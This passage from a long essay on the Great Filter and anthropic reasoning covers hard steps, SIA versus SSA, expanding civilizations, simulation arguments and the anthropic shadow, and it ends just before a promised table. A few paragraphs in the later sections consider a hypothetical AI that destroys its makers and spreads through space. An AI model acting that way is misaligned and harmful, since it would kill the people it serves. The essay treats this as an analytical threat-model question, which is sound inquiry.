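In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any one transition may have waited for the right conditions. He objects that the alternative does not explain why the waits were similar in length, or why they match the billion years that Earth has left. The match with the remaining time is somewhat surprising, but the similarity of the waits is weak support for Carter's model, which predicts much more irregular gaps. Telescopes may provide better evidence. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common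 on old enough Earth-like planets if there were no hard steps, and rare if photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was hard.

### What follows for the steps ahead

Even if our ancestors passed several hard steps, that is not evidence that they were generally good at passing them. In the model, they succeeded by luck, as happens on a few planets among a great many, and that luck gives their descendants no advantage at the next step.

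The steps still ahead are also likely to differ in kind from those already passed. Life survived for some two billion years before a cell with a nucleus evolved, whereas a civilization that destroys itself does not get another attempt. Hanson calls a step "try-once" if its outcome is permanent and only some outcomes allow further progress. He expects that if humanity spreads visibly through space, it will do so in far less than a million years, which is too short for another hard step of Carter's kind. The remaining steps would then be short delays and try-once steps. Try-once steps make success rarer without adding to the exponent n in the timing formula, so the dates of past transitions are not evidence of how dangerous they are.

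Because astronomers see no sign of other civilizations, the difficulty of the steps we have already passed is evidence about the difficulty of those that remain. Suppose that one planet in a trillion produces a civilization visible from far away. If only one in a trillion gets as far as we have, the remaining steps could all be easy. If one in a thousand gets this far, only one in a billion of those goes on to become visible. Whatever makes visible civilizations so rare, which Hanson calls the Great Filter, would lie mostly ahead of us in that case.

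Hanson therefore objects that Mills and colleagues ignore an alarming implication of their model. If no past step was hard, only an enormous try-once step in our future can explain the empty sky, unless visible expansion is impossible. Mills and colleagues are not convinced that the silence needs explaining, because searches have covered so little of the sky. But they predict that signs of technology will be common on old enough Earth-like planets. If astronomers find many oxygen-rich planets and thorough searches of them reveal no technology, either intelligence is a hard step or civilizations like ours rarely last.

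## The case that the hardest step is still ahead

If people learn to build spacecraft that can copy themselves, their descendants could settle the whole galaxy. Bostrom (2008) estimates in *Where Are They?* that this would take a couple of million years for probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, and about twenty million at a hundredth. Many planets are billions of years older than Earth, so if civilizations often took this path, one of them should have reached us long ago. Astronomers have seen no sign of any.

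*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine stages on the way from dead matter to visible expansion: a suitable star system, self-reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present state, and an "explosion" of colonization. The observable universe holds about a billion trillion stars, and apparently none has led to the last stage, so at least one transition must be far less likely than it looks. Hanson calls the combined improbability of all the transitions the Great Filter.

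The filter has to be enormous, because even if life evolved only once per galaxy, that would not explain why no civilization has arrived from another galaxy. Hanson works through a case with eleven steps, each with odds of one in a hundred, so only one candidate in 10²² passes them all. In his example, ten of the steps are behind us, but the last still leaves humanity only a 1% chance of spreading, so a filter can be mostly in the past and still leave us with poor odds.

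The inference fails if successful civilizations are common but don't expand, or expand invisibly. Perhaps they lose interest in growth, or set aside most of the universe as a nature reserve. These explanations have to hold for almost every civilization because, as Bostrom points out, a single expansionist one would be enough to fill the galaxy. Hanson also considers whether travel between stars might be practically impossible. That limit would apply to every civilization, and it would be less alarming, since people could still have a long future around the Sun.

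### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Bostrom hopes that probes to Mars will find no trace of life. If life arose independently on two planets in one solar system, it must have arisen on millions of planets across the galaxy, so the origin of life cannot be the filter. Fossils of complex animals would be worse, because they would rule out more of the past steps as the filter. Hanson thinks radio signals from another civilization would also be bad news, and the closer the source, the worse the news.

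Suppose you think one step accounts for the whole filter, and you give a 50% probability to the origin of life, 35% to some step between simple life and vertebrates, 5% to the step from vertebrates to us, and 10% to a step still ahead. Finding bacteria on Mars would rule out the origin of life and raise the probability that the step is still ahead from 10% to 20%. Finding a vertebrate skeleton there would leave only the last two possibilities and raise it to 67%. These figures assume that life on Mars began independently. If life had spread from one planet to the other, Hanson says, we would not learn much.

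Bostrom argues that a late filter would also have to destroy nearly every civilization that faces it, so a danger with a good chance of destroying humanity is not enough. Asteroids and supervolcanoes don't qualify, because some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them. A collapse like Rome's doesn't qualify either, because it delays progress by a few thousand years at most. His best candidate is a technology that practically every advanced civilization discovers and that destroys almost all of them. An artificial intelligence that destroyed its makers and then colonized the galaxy could not be the filter, because its expansion would be as visible as theirs would have been.

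None of this reasoning counts our own existence as evidence for a late filter. Bostrom thinks that in a big enough universe, our existence is no guide to how easily intelligence evolves. In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu cites work by Sandberg and colleagues that allows for more than 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty about how often life begins. That leaves so much room for an early filter that, without some further argument, the lack of any sign of alien life is only modest evidence for a late one and need not be very alarming.

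### Grace's three worlds

Grace (2010) made the further argument in *SIA doomsday* by combining the filter with SIA. Hanson explained it the same year in a blog post, *Very Bad News*, using Grace's diagram of three possible worlds with three planets each. The worlds differ only in where the filter lies. The table counts the planets that reach each stage if the filter stops two out of three.

| | World 1: filter before life | World 2: filter before intelligence | World 3: filter before colonization |
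|---|---|---|---|
| Planets with life | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Planets with a civilization like ours | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Planets that colonize space | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability beforehand | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability under SIA | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

You know that your planet has recently acquired intelligent life, so it must be one of the five planets in the second row. Under SIA, each of the five is equally likely to be yours. Three of them are in World 3, so the probability that the filter lies ahead rises from 33% to 60%.

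Grace used three planets for simplicity, but a realistic filter produces a far larger shift. If each world has a million planets and only one in a million gets through the filter, then Worlds 1 and 2 each contain one civilization like ours and World 3 contains a million. SIA then gives World 3 a probability of 99.9998%.

Xu quotes a more striking example from Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010). Someone thinks there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that half of the filter lies ahead, and is otherwise sure that the future part is no stronger than one in ten. SIA would still leave this person fairly confident of a large future filter. On Hanson's figure of 10²² for the whole filter, one candidate in 10¹¹ reaches our stage if half of the filter is ahead, and one in 10²¹ does if only a factor of ten is ahead. SIA therefore favours the late filter by 10¹⁰ to one,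 which turns odds of a billion to one against it into ten to one in its favour.

Xu also describes a model that spreads the uncertainty more evenly. One star in 10¹⁰ produces a civilization that expands, and the probability that a star produces a civilization like ours could have any order of magnitude between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1. Beforehand, there is a 10% chance that more than one star in ten produces such a civilization, in which case fewer than one civilization in a billion expands. Under SIA that chance is 90%. Xu adds that the model is too simple at the top of the range, where we would have noticed our neighbours. (Xu's main claim is that simulated observers, whom the model leaves out, reverse the result.)

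Hanson had relied on SIA to reject the doomsday argument since 1998. After reading Grace, he drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity and became much more eager to build refuges.

### Why SIA doesn't cancel this argument too

Grace answers this in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*. SIA cancels the ordinary doomsday argument because every hypothesis contains exactly one person with your birth rank, but in the filter argument the number of people in your position varies between hypotheses.

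Suppose that 100 observers live at later stages whatever happens, and that either 10 or 1,000 live at ours. The share of observers at our stage is 9% in the first case and 91% in the second, so SSA favours the larger number by ten to one. SIA uses the number of observers at our stage rather than their share, so it favours the larger number by a hundred to one and, in this example, strengthens the pessimistic conclusion.

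This seems to conflict with Carlsmith's version of SIA, which counts only people who share all your evidence. You know Earth's mass, its distance from the Sun and much of its history, and probably no other planet in the observable universe matches all of these. Whether the filter is early or late, there is only one planet nearby where anyone sees exactly what you see, which seems to give you nothing to update on. A forum post, *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, originally rejected Grace's argument on these grounds.

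The post later withdrew the objection, because it had compared "the filter is early and you exist" with "the filter is late and you exist". This comparison assumes that you exist, which is the fact that is supposed to be evidence. Suppose Earth is one of four planets, and life arises on only one of them if the filter is early but on all four if it is late. If you are sure to exist whenever Earth has life, the probability that you exist is 1/4 with an early filter and 1 with a late one. Hypotheses about how long humanity will last share the same past, so your existence is equally likely under each of them.

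### Do the other rules agree?

Grace's thesis applies SIA, SSA and full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) to the filter. FNC uses no sampling assumption and updates on the fact that somebody with exactly your memories exists. Such a person is more likely to exist in a world with more civilizations like ours, so FNC generally gives much the same answer as SIA.

SSA's implications depend on the reference class. Grace explains in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, her summary of the thesis, that SSA affects only the steps between stages that are at least partly in the class. If the class includes only us and our successors, SSA favours a larger filter ahead, much as in the doomsday argument. If it also includes earlier creatures, SSA also favours smaller filters behind us. The next table applies this to the three worlds, counting each planet as one observer at each stage it reaches.

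| Rule | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 (filter ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA or FNC | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| SSA, only civilizations at our stage | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| SSA, our stage and later | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| SSA, all three stages | 35% | 21% | 45% |

Civilizations that colonize space would have far more people than ours. If the reference class includes those people, they dominate the total in all three worlds, and SSA's result for our stage and later approaches SIA's 60%.

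Grace concludes that we should expect a greater risk of extinction as long as one of the three rules is correct. But Grace also notes in the thesis that SSA gives different results with some parameters, and the second row of the table is a clear exception. Someone who compares humanity only with civilizations at the same stage has no reason to change their estimate of where the filter lies, which is in effect Bostrom's position. The agreement is therefore not quite as broad as Grace suggests, though a follower of SSA who includes our descendants in the reference class must still accept Grace's conclusion.

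### Objections about time and size

Grace's diagram leaves out the age of the universe. Suppose a civilization arose 2,000 years after its galaxy formed. An empty sky would not surprise its members, since hardly any other civilization could have arisen before theirs. If it had arisen after a trillion years, an empty sky would be overwhelming evidence of a filter. We know roughly when we live, so SIA should count only civilizations that reach our stage at about the same time as us. Critics object that SIA then implies only that many civilizations are at our level now, all of which could be about to succeed. SIA even favours a world in which life takes billions of years to start, no filter ever stops it, and civilizations everywhere reach our stage together.

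The number of civilizations could have jumped from almost none to a great many within a few million years, but that would be a remarkable coincidence, because a few million years is a tiny part of the galaxy's age. Without such a jump, if there are many civilizations now, there were also many long enough ago to have spread, and they didn't. Grace replies that we need SIA only to draw conclusions about the past and present. If the filter has so far come just after our stage, it probably won't have moved before we reach it.

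A second objection is that the effect of SIA depends on the prior probabilities. In one example, there are two possible worlds with an early filter and two with a late one, all equally likely, and one world in each pair has twice as many civilizations like ours as the other. SIA doubles the weight of the more populous world in each pair, so the probability of a late filter stays at 50%. SIA can even make an early filter more likely. If the late-filter worlds start at 60% and 30% and the early-filter worlds at 3.3% and 6.7%, and the second world in each pair is the more populous, SIA raises the probability of an early filter from 10% to 12%.

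Grace answers that these examples pair large early-filter worlds with small late-filter ones. For worlds of any given size, SIA favours the late filter. She compares an urn of odd-numbered balls with an urn of odd and even ones. Somebody draws an unknown number of balls from one urn and reports that number 17 came up, which ordinarily favours the urn with only odd numbers. You have no reason to avoid that conclusion by supposing that people draw twice as many balls from the mixed urn. There is also no obvious reason why a universe in which life seldom begins should have more planets, let alone the billions of times more needed to offset a strong filter. The objection does show that the argument depends on a prior, and it is harder to dismiss if the universe is infinite and a follower of SIA has to compare densities instead of numbers.

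### Civilizations that would have taken our place

Grace's worlds also leave out how an expanding civilization would affect others. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, supposes that some civilizations spread from galaxy to galaxy in all directions at the same speed, v, a fraction of the speed of light. No civilization like ours can arise in space they already occupy. Under SIA, a high rate of such civilizations is more likely, because they too pass through our stage, but if the rate were very high, they would have overrun our galaxy before we evolved.

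Combining the two considerations, Olson finds that the probability that at least one expanding civilization is visible from Earth is 1 − v³, and that the expected number is 1/v³ − 1. At half the speed of light, the probability is 87.5% and the expected number is seven. At nine tenths, the probability drops to 27%, because a very fast civilization arrives soon after its light.

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, use the same picture to estimate humanity's own prospects. Their model has three unknowns. Human-stage civilizations arise in unoccupied space at a rate set by γ, a fraction q of them go on to expand, and v is the highest practical speed of expansion. The share of space that is still unoccupied today is:

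e^(−γqv³s)

Here s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The number of civilizations in our position is proportional to γ times this share. Olson and Ord know almost nothing about γ, so they give every order of magnitude the same prior probability, which makes the prior density proportional to 1/γ. Adding up over all values of γ gives the weight that SIA attaches to each combination of q and v:

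∫ γ e^(−γqv³s) × (1/γ) dγ = 1/(qv³s)

If few civilizations expand (small q), or all expand slowly (small v), the universe has room for many more civilizations like ours. Under SIA, the prior P(q) therefore becomes P(q)/q and P(v) becomes P(v)/v³, each rescaled to add up to 1.

If you think the speed limit is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the SIA weights are 1/0.1³ = 1,000 and 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.4, so you become 99.9% confident in the lower speed. SIA has a similar effect on estimates of survival. If you think it equally likely that half of civilizations like ours expand or that one in a thousand does, the weights are 2 and 1,000, and your estimate of our chance of expanding drops from about 25% to 0.2%.

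### What a survey of the sky could change

Astronomers could look for these civilizations. If a survey would detect a fraction f of the ones in view and finds none, the factor 1/v³ changes to:

1/(v³ + f(1 − v³))

The table applies this to the two lectures.

| Share of visible civilizations that the survey would detect | Probability of the lower speed after finding none |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
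| 1% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% |

SIA favours low speeds combined with high rates of appearance, in which case we should see many civilizations in the sky. Finding none would therefore be surprising, and a perfect survey that found none would restore the original even odds. If a survey finds any, astronomers can work out the speed from the shapes of the regions those civilizations occupy. Olson and Ord leave open how far existing observations have already moved the odds back towards even.

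No survey changes the estimate of q, whether it finds zero civilizations or many, because it measures how often expanding civilizations appear, which depends on γ multiplied by q. If they are rare, it could be because few planets get as far as we have or because few civilizations like ours go on to expand, and a survey can't show which. Only humanity's own spread through the cosmos would reverse the shift, returning P(q)/q to P(q), and by then it would be too late to help anyone plan for the dangers.

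A low q need not mean extinction, since a civilization might choose to stay at home. But Olson and Ord show that, under SIA, this choice can't be the whole explanation. If q is the product of several independent probabilities, such as those of surviving long enough to expand and then deciding to, SIA divides the prior for each by the probability itself. This makes every risk that all such civilizations face look worse than before, but not dangers peculiar to Earth.

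These shifts are this large only if civilizations like ours might be common. If q might be as low as one in 10,000 and v as low as 0.1, the formulas above hold only if the range for γ extends to more than about 10,000 civilizations per billion years in a cube of space a billion light-years on a side. Someone certain that intelligent life is far rarer than that would see a smaller shift, or none. Olson and Ord consider the required rate modest, since a single supercluster half a billion light-years across contains around 100,000 galaxies.

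They also propose a test. Their reasoning predicts that fast spacecraft will prove surprisingly hard to build, and that a fifth of the speed of light, the target for Breakthrough Starshot's probes, is probably near the limit for anyone. If engineers found that much higher speeds were practical over intergalactic distances, that would be strong evidence against SIA or the model, and the added fear of extinction would lose its support. Failure to reach such speeds would be much weaker evidence in favour, because anyone who thinks interstellar engineering is difficult also expects it.

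## How spreading civilizations and simulated observers change the filter argument

So far, expanding civilizations have mattered to the argument because they leave less room for others to arise. They might also explain why humans have appeared so early in the history of the universe.

### A deadline for civilizations

About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, and the smallest last up to two thousand times as long. In the hard-steps model, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million (10⁶) times more likely to complete six hard steps. Unless something makes the planets of small stars unsuitable, nearly all civilizations should appear in the distant future.

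In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson and three colleagues calculate how early today is among the dates when civilizations would arise if none prevented others from arising. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, today is in the earliest 1% of those dates under almost all of their assumptions. Even if planets stay habitable for at most 10 billion years, today is in the earliest 11%, assuming six hard steps.

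Snyder-Beattie and colleagues inferred from a similar mismatch that planets around red dwarfs are much less habitable than Earth. Hanson and colleagues think this inference relies too much on life elsewhere resembling ours. The usual objections to these planets, such as stellar flares, rule out only paths to intelligence like the one on Earth. An ocean world, for example, would avoid most of these problems.

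Their own explanation is that observers like us face a deadline. If a few civilizations expand in all directions at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy and never die out, nobody can later arise in that space and see the empty sky that we see. If such civilizations will soon fill the universe, everyone who sees an empty sky has to arise early, however long planets last.

The model has three unknowns, and Hanson and colleagues fit each to something we can observe. They use Earth's history to estimate the number of hard steps, which determines how steeply the birth rate of civilizations rises with time. Their middle value is 6, and their plausible range is 3 to 12. They set the overall rate by treating today's date as a random draw from the dates at which expanding civilizations begin. They infer the speed of expansion from the empty sky. Slow expanders would leave huge altered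 regions for us to see, whereas most civilizations that expanded at nearly the speed of light would already be here if we could see them, so speeds below about a third of the speed of light are unlikely.

Using our date in this way does not assume that humanity will expand. Hanson and colleagues compare it to judging that you could jump 1.3 metres on a strange planet instead of the usual half metre. You could infer something about the planet's gravity from this even if you never jumped.

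On these estimates, expanding civilizations arise about once per million galaxies and already hold 40–50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they will meet another civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The model does not estimate how likely humanity is to become an expanding civilization. Hanson and colleagues suppose that expanding civilizations grow out of quiet ones, which are much harder to see, and that one in R quiet civilizations starts to expand. The table shows how large R must be for us to expect even one other quiet civilization, assuming that each lasts a million years.

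| Where the other quiet civilization would be | Value of R required |
|---|---|
| Active anywhere that its signals could be reaching us from now | over 1,000 |
| In our galaxy at any time in the past | over 10,000 |
| Active in our galaxy now | over 10 million |

Anyone who thinks humanity has a decent chance of expanding should therefore expect to find nobody else in the galaxy. (In a Twitter poll by one of the four, the median answer put that chance at about 40%.) Finding the remains of another civilization nearby would suggest that very few civilizations like ours ever expand. Olson and Ord's calculation showed that SIA supports the same conclusion even before anyone searches.

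### Is the deadline needed?

The deadline argument depends on how typical our date is, so it relies on SSA. A replication of the model with an explicit sampling rule found that the original uses two different reference classes.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps partly from the time Earth has left. In effect, this compares us with observers on planets that stay habitable about as long as Earth. But to show that we are early, they compare us with all civilizations, including any on planets that last for trillions of years. If we use the narrower comparison throughout, a fairly large number of hard steps is reasonable, but we are no longer especially early, because star formation is declining and nearly all life on planets with Earth's lifespan will appear within about the next 50 billion years. If we use the wider comparison throughout, our date is evidence against there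 being both many hard steps and very long-lived planets, since together they would make us so unusual.

The deadline would not make us typical either. Suppose that planets first became suitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang, and that expanding civilizations will have taken all the space by 20 billion. Long-lived planets would then have up to 15 billion years to produce a civilization, about three times as long as Earth took. With six hard steps, a planet that had the full 15 billion years would be about 3⁶, or 729, times as likely as Earth to produce one. There may still be other reasons to believe in many hard steps, such as how difficult the individual transitions look, and these would bring back some of the puzzle.

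The replication starts with a wide range for each unknown, and its middle set of assumptions implies a median of about one civilization per observable universe. It then accounts for the facts that we belong to a civilization, that this civilization arose 4.5 billion years into Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years, and that we see no expanding civilizations. Under SSA, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe is between 64% and 95%, depending on the prior and the reference class. Under SIA, it is less than 0.1%. The SSA result depends heavily on whether planets around small stars can support advanced life. If we knew they could, SSA would also favour the existence of other expanding civilizations, because they would explain why we arose so early.

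The world that best fits the evidence under both rules has five hard steps, each taking 75 billion years on average, and no habitable planets around red dwarfs. In that world, about 2.5% of civilizations like ours expand, giving about 7,000 expanding civilizations in a volume the size of the observable universe. They already hold 22% of that volume, and the first of them would probably become visible from Earth in about 1.5 billion years.

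The 2.5% is a poor guide to humanity's chances, because the replication allows no value below 1% and SIA pushes the fraction towards the bottom of whatever range the prior allows. The best-fitting world is also not necessarily a probable one. SSA still favours our being alone, because many other combinations of values also fit fairly well and contain no one else.

### How much would be left for us

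Under SIA, the lack of visitors gives a surprisingly definite estimate of how common expanding civilizations are. Let k be the number of them that, on some hypothesis, we would expect to have reached our galaxy by now. The probability that none has arrived is about e^(−k). For a fixed chance that a civilization like ours goes on to expand, the number of civilizations in our position is proportional to k. SIA therefore gives each hypothesis the weight:

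P(k) × k × e^(−k)

The table applies this to four hypotheses that start out equally probable.

| Expected arrivals by now (k) | Probability after seeing that none has arrived | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 19% |
| 1 | 16% | 78% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.1% |

Under SIA, we should expect the universe to contain about as many civilizations as it can without making it very surprising that others have left our galaxy untouched, whereas without SIA we could easily be alone.

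A computer simulation extends this calculation into the future. It assumes that civilizations travel at 80% of the speed of light, that they usually take about as long to evolve as ours did, and that the rate at which Earth-like planets form peaked billions of years ago. Under SIA, probes leaving Earth now would find on average that other civilizations had already taken 95% of the space within reach. Our probes would reach the remaining 5% first, but other civilizations would eventually have reached about two thirds of it if we had not. This share stays between roughly 50% and 80% under different assumptions about speed, planet formation and the time needed to evolve.

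If this is right, a great future for the universe depends much less on us. Someone who values other civilizations as much as our own should count only the space that would stay empty without us. Ensuring that humanity survives to expand is then worth about 36% of what it would be worth if no other civilization were going to reach that space. Someone who expects other civilizations to do more harm than good has an additional reason to want humanity to survive, which is to keep them from taking the space.

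The calculation leaves out Grace's worry that hardly any civilization at our stage manages to expand. If that is the case, civilizations like ours could be very common, and nearly all of the reachable universe would still stay empty.

### Dangers that would be visible

These models count a civilization as expanding even if the one that created it has died out. An artificial intelligence that destroyed its makers and then spread through space would set the deadline just as its makers would have. The fraction of civilizations that expand may therefore be much larger than the fraction that have a great future.

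For the same reason, such an AI can't be the late filter, as Bostrom pointed out. *SIA says AI is no big threat* further argues that SIA makes us much less likely to build an AI that reshapes everything within reach. If another civilization in our part of the universe had reached our stage and built one, we would expect to see the results. If we are about to build one, the whole Great Filter must be behind us, but SIA strongly favours a large filter ahead.

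The argument supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The evidence counts against any vast and visible expansion from Earth, whether humans or machines direct it. It does not change the relative odds of the two, so someone who thinks that machines would probably take control if anything spread from Earth has no reason to revise that view. It also gives no reason to think an AI is less likely to kill everyone and then break down or stay where it is.

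How much an empty sky should worry us depends on our prior probabilities and the sampling rule. The next table uses made-up priors for four possibilities.

| Hypothesis | Beforehand | After seeing an empty sky | Under SIA as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilizations are common and become visible | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Civilizations are common but stay invisible | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| Civilizations are common but destroy themselves | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
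| Civilizations are rare | 70% | 87.5% | about 0% |

A world in which many civilizations fall to a spreading AI belongs in the first row, which we can rule out because we see no sign of spreading civilizations in the sky. This is slightly too strong, because very fast expanders would usually have taken our place before we could see them. The risk that civilizations generally destroy themselves hardly changes without SIA but rises tenfold with it, and that increase applies only to dangers that leave no visible trace.

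This test applies to other dangers too. If physics experiments often set off a collapse of empty space that spread at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, astronomers would see its effects on distant stars, but they could not see a collapse spreading at the speed of light before it reached them. Hanson and colleagues note that their model could treat a civilization that triggered one as an expanding civilization.

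### Could machines expand quietly?

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) questions whether successful expansion would be visible. Once machines can run mines, factories and computers in space without people, a civilization can send small probes to other stars using few of its resources. These could carry archives, instruments and stored genomes as insurance against a disaster at home. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly the solar energy that reaches a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours.

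Ivliev expects these probes to use little power and to copy themselves only within strict limits, because uncontrolled copying would be dangerous. Astronomers have searched for galaxies that give off the waste heat of an enormous civilization and found no clear case, but these searches would miss such probes.

This is a fair warning against treating the lack of waste heat as proof that nobody has expanded, but it is a weak solution to the puzzle of the empty sky. Ivliev, an independent researcher, describes the proposal as incremental. It contains no new mechanism, and its numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates. Ivliev also doubts that every advanced civilization would stay at home, because their values will differ and a single exception could seed a large region. But the same argument counts against the proposal, because a single civilization that expanded conspicuously would be easy to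 detect, so nearly all of them would have to choose to be quiet.

Quiet probes should also have reached the Solar System by now if an old civilization nearby had sent them. Ivliev accepts that the lack of known probes is informative, although people have barely looked for them. He prefers the explanation that no such civilization arose close enough to reach us, which places the filter before large-scale machine expansion. This explanation therefore gives little support to the idea that a spreading AI silences other civilizations. An AI that wanted as much matter and energy as possible would have even less reason to be quiet.

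### Simulated people

Grace's argument counts only non-simulated people on planets whose inhabitants have not yet colonized space. Xu, in a post based on interviews with Carl Shulman, objects that space-colonizing civilizations could use computers to simulate far more people who appear to be in our position.

The idea comes from Bostrom's simulation argument, which concludes that at least one of three claims is true. The first is that humanity will very probably go extinct before it becomes a "posthuman" civilization, one advanced enough to simulate many people like its ancestors. The second is that posthuman civilizations hardly ever do this. The third is that we are almost certainly living in a simulation. If the first two claims are false, simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated people, and nothing in our experience shows that we are not simulated.

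Bostrom's argument does not establish which claim is true, but SIA strongly favours the third. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one civilization in a hundred eventually runs a billion simulations of a civilization like ours, and a 99% chance that nobody runs any. In the first case, there are ten million simulated civilizations for every natural one. If your reference class is everyone in our apparent position, SSA leaves the chance of simulations at 1%, so you are probably not simulated. SIA multiplies that 1% by ten million, so the odds that you are simulated are about 100,000 to one.

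Xu uses the same reasoning against the late filter. The argument requires that simulated people can have experiences like ours, that some expanding civilizations want to create them, and that the resources of a colonized galaxy can support vastly more of them than natural planets do. It can work even if these conditions are unlikely. In Xu's example, a galaxy-spanning civilization produces a trillion times as many people in our position as there would be if civilizations were common but never expanded. Even if such simulations had only a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, SIA would still favour that world by about a million to one.

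Three new hypothetical worlds show what happens to Grace's conclusion. They start out equally probable and differ in how many natural civilizations reach our stage and how many of those expand. An expanding civilization that runs simulations creates 10¹⁸ copies of a civilization like ours, a trillion times the number of natural civilizations in World C.

| | World A: early filter | World B: late filter | World C: nobody expands |
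|---|---|---|---|
| Natural civilizations at our stage | 1 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Civilizations that expand | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability under SIA without simulations | 1 in 2 million | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under SIA with simulations | 50% | 50% | 1 in 2 trillion |

Without simulations, SIA gives the early filter almost no probability. With simulations, the million natural civilizations in World B add a negligible amount to the 10¹⁸ simulated ones, so Worlds A and B are equally probable again. The probability of World C falls almost to zero because it contains no one to run simulations.

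SIA therefore favours worlds in which expanding civilizations are common enough to use most of the universe's resources. Among these worlds, it hardly favours a filter before our stage over one after it, or the reverse. The replication of the Hanson model tested several versions of this idea, in which expanding civilizations simulate their own past or a representative range of civilizations. In all of them, the probability under SIA that we are alone in the observable universe is at most 0.2%.

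Xu does not endorse SIA and claims only that people who accept it can't stop at Grace's conclusion. That seems right, because in both arguments the number of people in our position outweighs almost any prior doubt, so it would be arbitrary to count natural people and ignore simulated ones. A defender of Grace's conclusion would need a reason to be almost certain that simulated people could never have experiences like ours, or that nobody would ever create them in large numbers.

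### What this means for our own future

A simulated civilization has poor long-run prospects, because simulating one planet for a few centuries, with the sky as a backdrop, takes much less computation than simulating a civilization that spreads through galaxies. Whoever runs the simulation can also end it at any time. The simulators have the vast future, but it may not be great either, if a civilization that fills galaxies with people reliving earlier wars and diseases falls short of the demanding standard that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe.

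If we learned that we were not simulated, Grace's pessimistic conclusion would fully apply again. We would then count only the natural civilizations in the three worlds. Two of these 2,000,001 civilizations expand, so the chance that ours would be one of them is about one in a million.

The argument also weakens the evidence it started from. If we are in a simulation, the simplest explanation for an empty sky is that whoever built it left out the aliens. The empty sky would then be weak evidence about how often civilizations succeed in the universe outside the simulation.

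A person deciding what to do may be able to set much of this aside. Suppose she cares about total good and thinks of her choice as deciding what everyone in her exact position does. Simulated versions of her can affect little, so nearly all the long-run impact comes from the natural ones. In World A, one civilization like hers is certain to expand. In World B, there are a million such civilizations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of expanding. The expected number that expand is one in both worlds, so she can give them the same weight as she did before any anthropic reasoning. In World C, her choices have almost no effect on the long-run future, so that world hardly matters to her plans. This reasoning is close to anthropic decision theory, which Stuart Armstrong developed and Xu prefers to SIA.

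## Whether a record of survival is evidence of safety

The filter arguments base estimates of humanity's prospects on what astronomers see, or fail to see, around other stars. For many dangers, Earth's own history looks like a better guide. Life has lasted here for nearly 4 billion years and *Homo sapiens* for about 200,000. It is unclear whether this record is evidence that catastrophes that would end either of them are rare, because nobody would be here to record such a catastrophe if it had happened.

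### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who estimate a risk from past events will set it too low if the event might have killed everyone. Suppose that in some period an enormous volcanic eruption happens with probability P, and that observers survive it with probability Q. Among the planets that still have observers afterwards, the share with an eruption in their past is:

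PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose P, the chance of an eruption, is 50% and Q, the chance that observers survive one, is 10%. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 have an eruption, and observers survive on 50 of those. So 550 planets still have observers, and only 50 of these, about 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković had already defined this ratio in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), which calls inferences from the past "rather useless" when the ratio is much greater than 1.

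The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly have wiped us out. For example, nobody could find traces of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit Earth in the last million years, and they say this doesn't mean that such impacts have a negligible probability. They call the unobservable part of the past the anthropic shadow.

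They expect the bias to affect poorly understood dangers whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth, such as impacts, supervolcanoes and giant solar flares. It hardly affects the risk of a collision with a passing star, because astronomers can calculate that risk from nearby stars. The Moon preserves craters that erosion would remove on Earth, but scientists cannot yet date enough of them to check the impact rate independently.

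The shadow would also undermine a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out in 1983 that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and the Moon for 4.5 billion years with more energy than any accelerator could produce. One feared accident is vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and leave no survivors. Q would then be zero, so Ćirković and colleagues say that the long survival of the Earth and Moon should not reassure us.

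### Survival is evidence too

The arithmetic of the shadow is correct, because survivors do find fewer eruptions in their past than the average planet has. But survivors also know that they survived, which is less likely on a dangerous planet. The probability of surviving the period is 1 − P + PQ. Given survival, the probability of a clean record, with no eruption at all, is (1 − P)/(1 − P + PQ). Multiplying the two gives:

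(1 − P + PQ) × (1 − P)/(1 − P + PQ) = 1 − P

Someone who had never heard of the shadow would use this figure. The table applies the calculation to ten periods in a row, with Q still at 10%.

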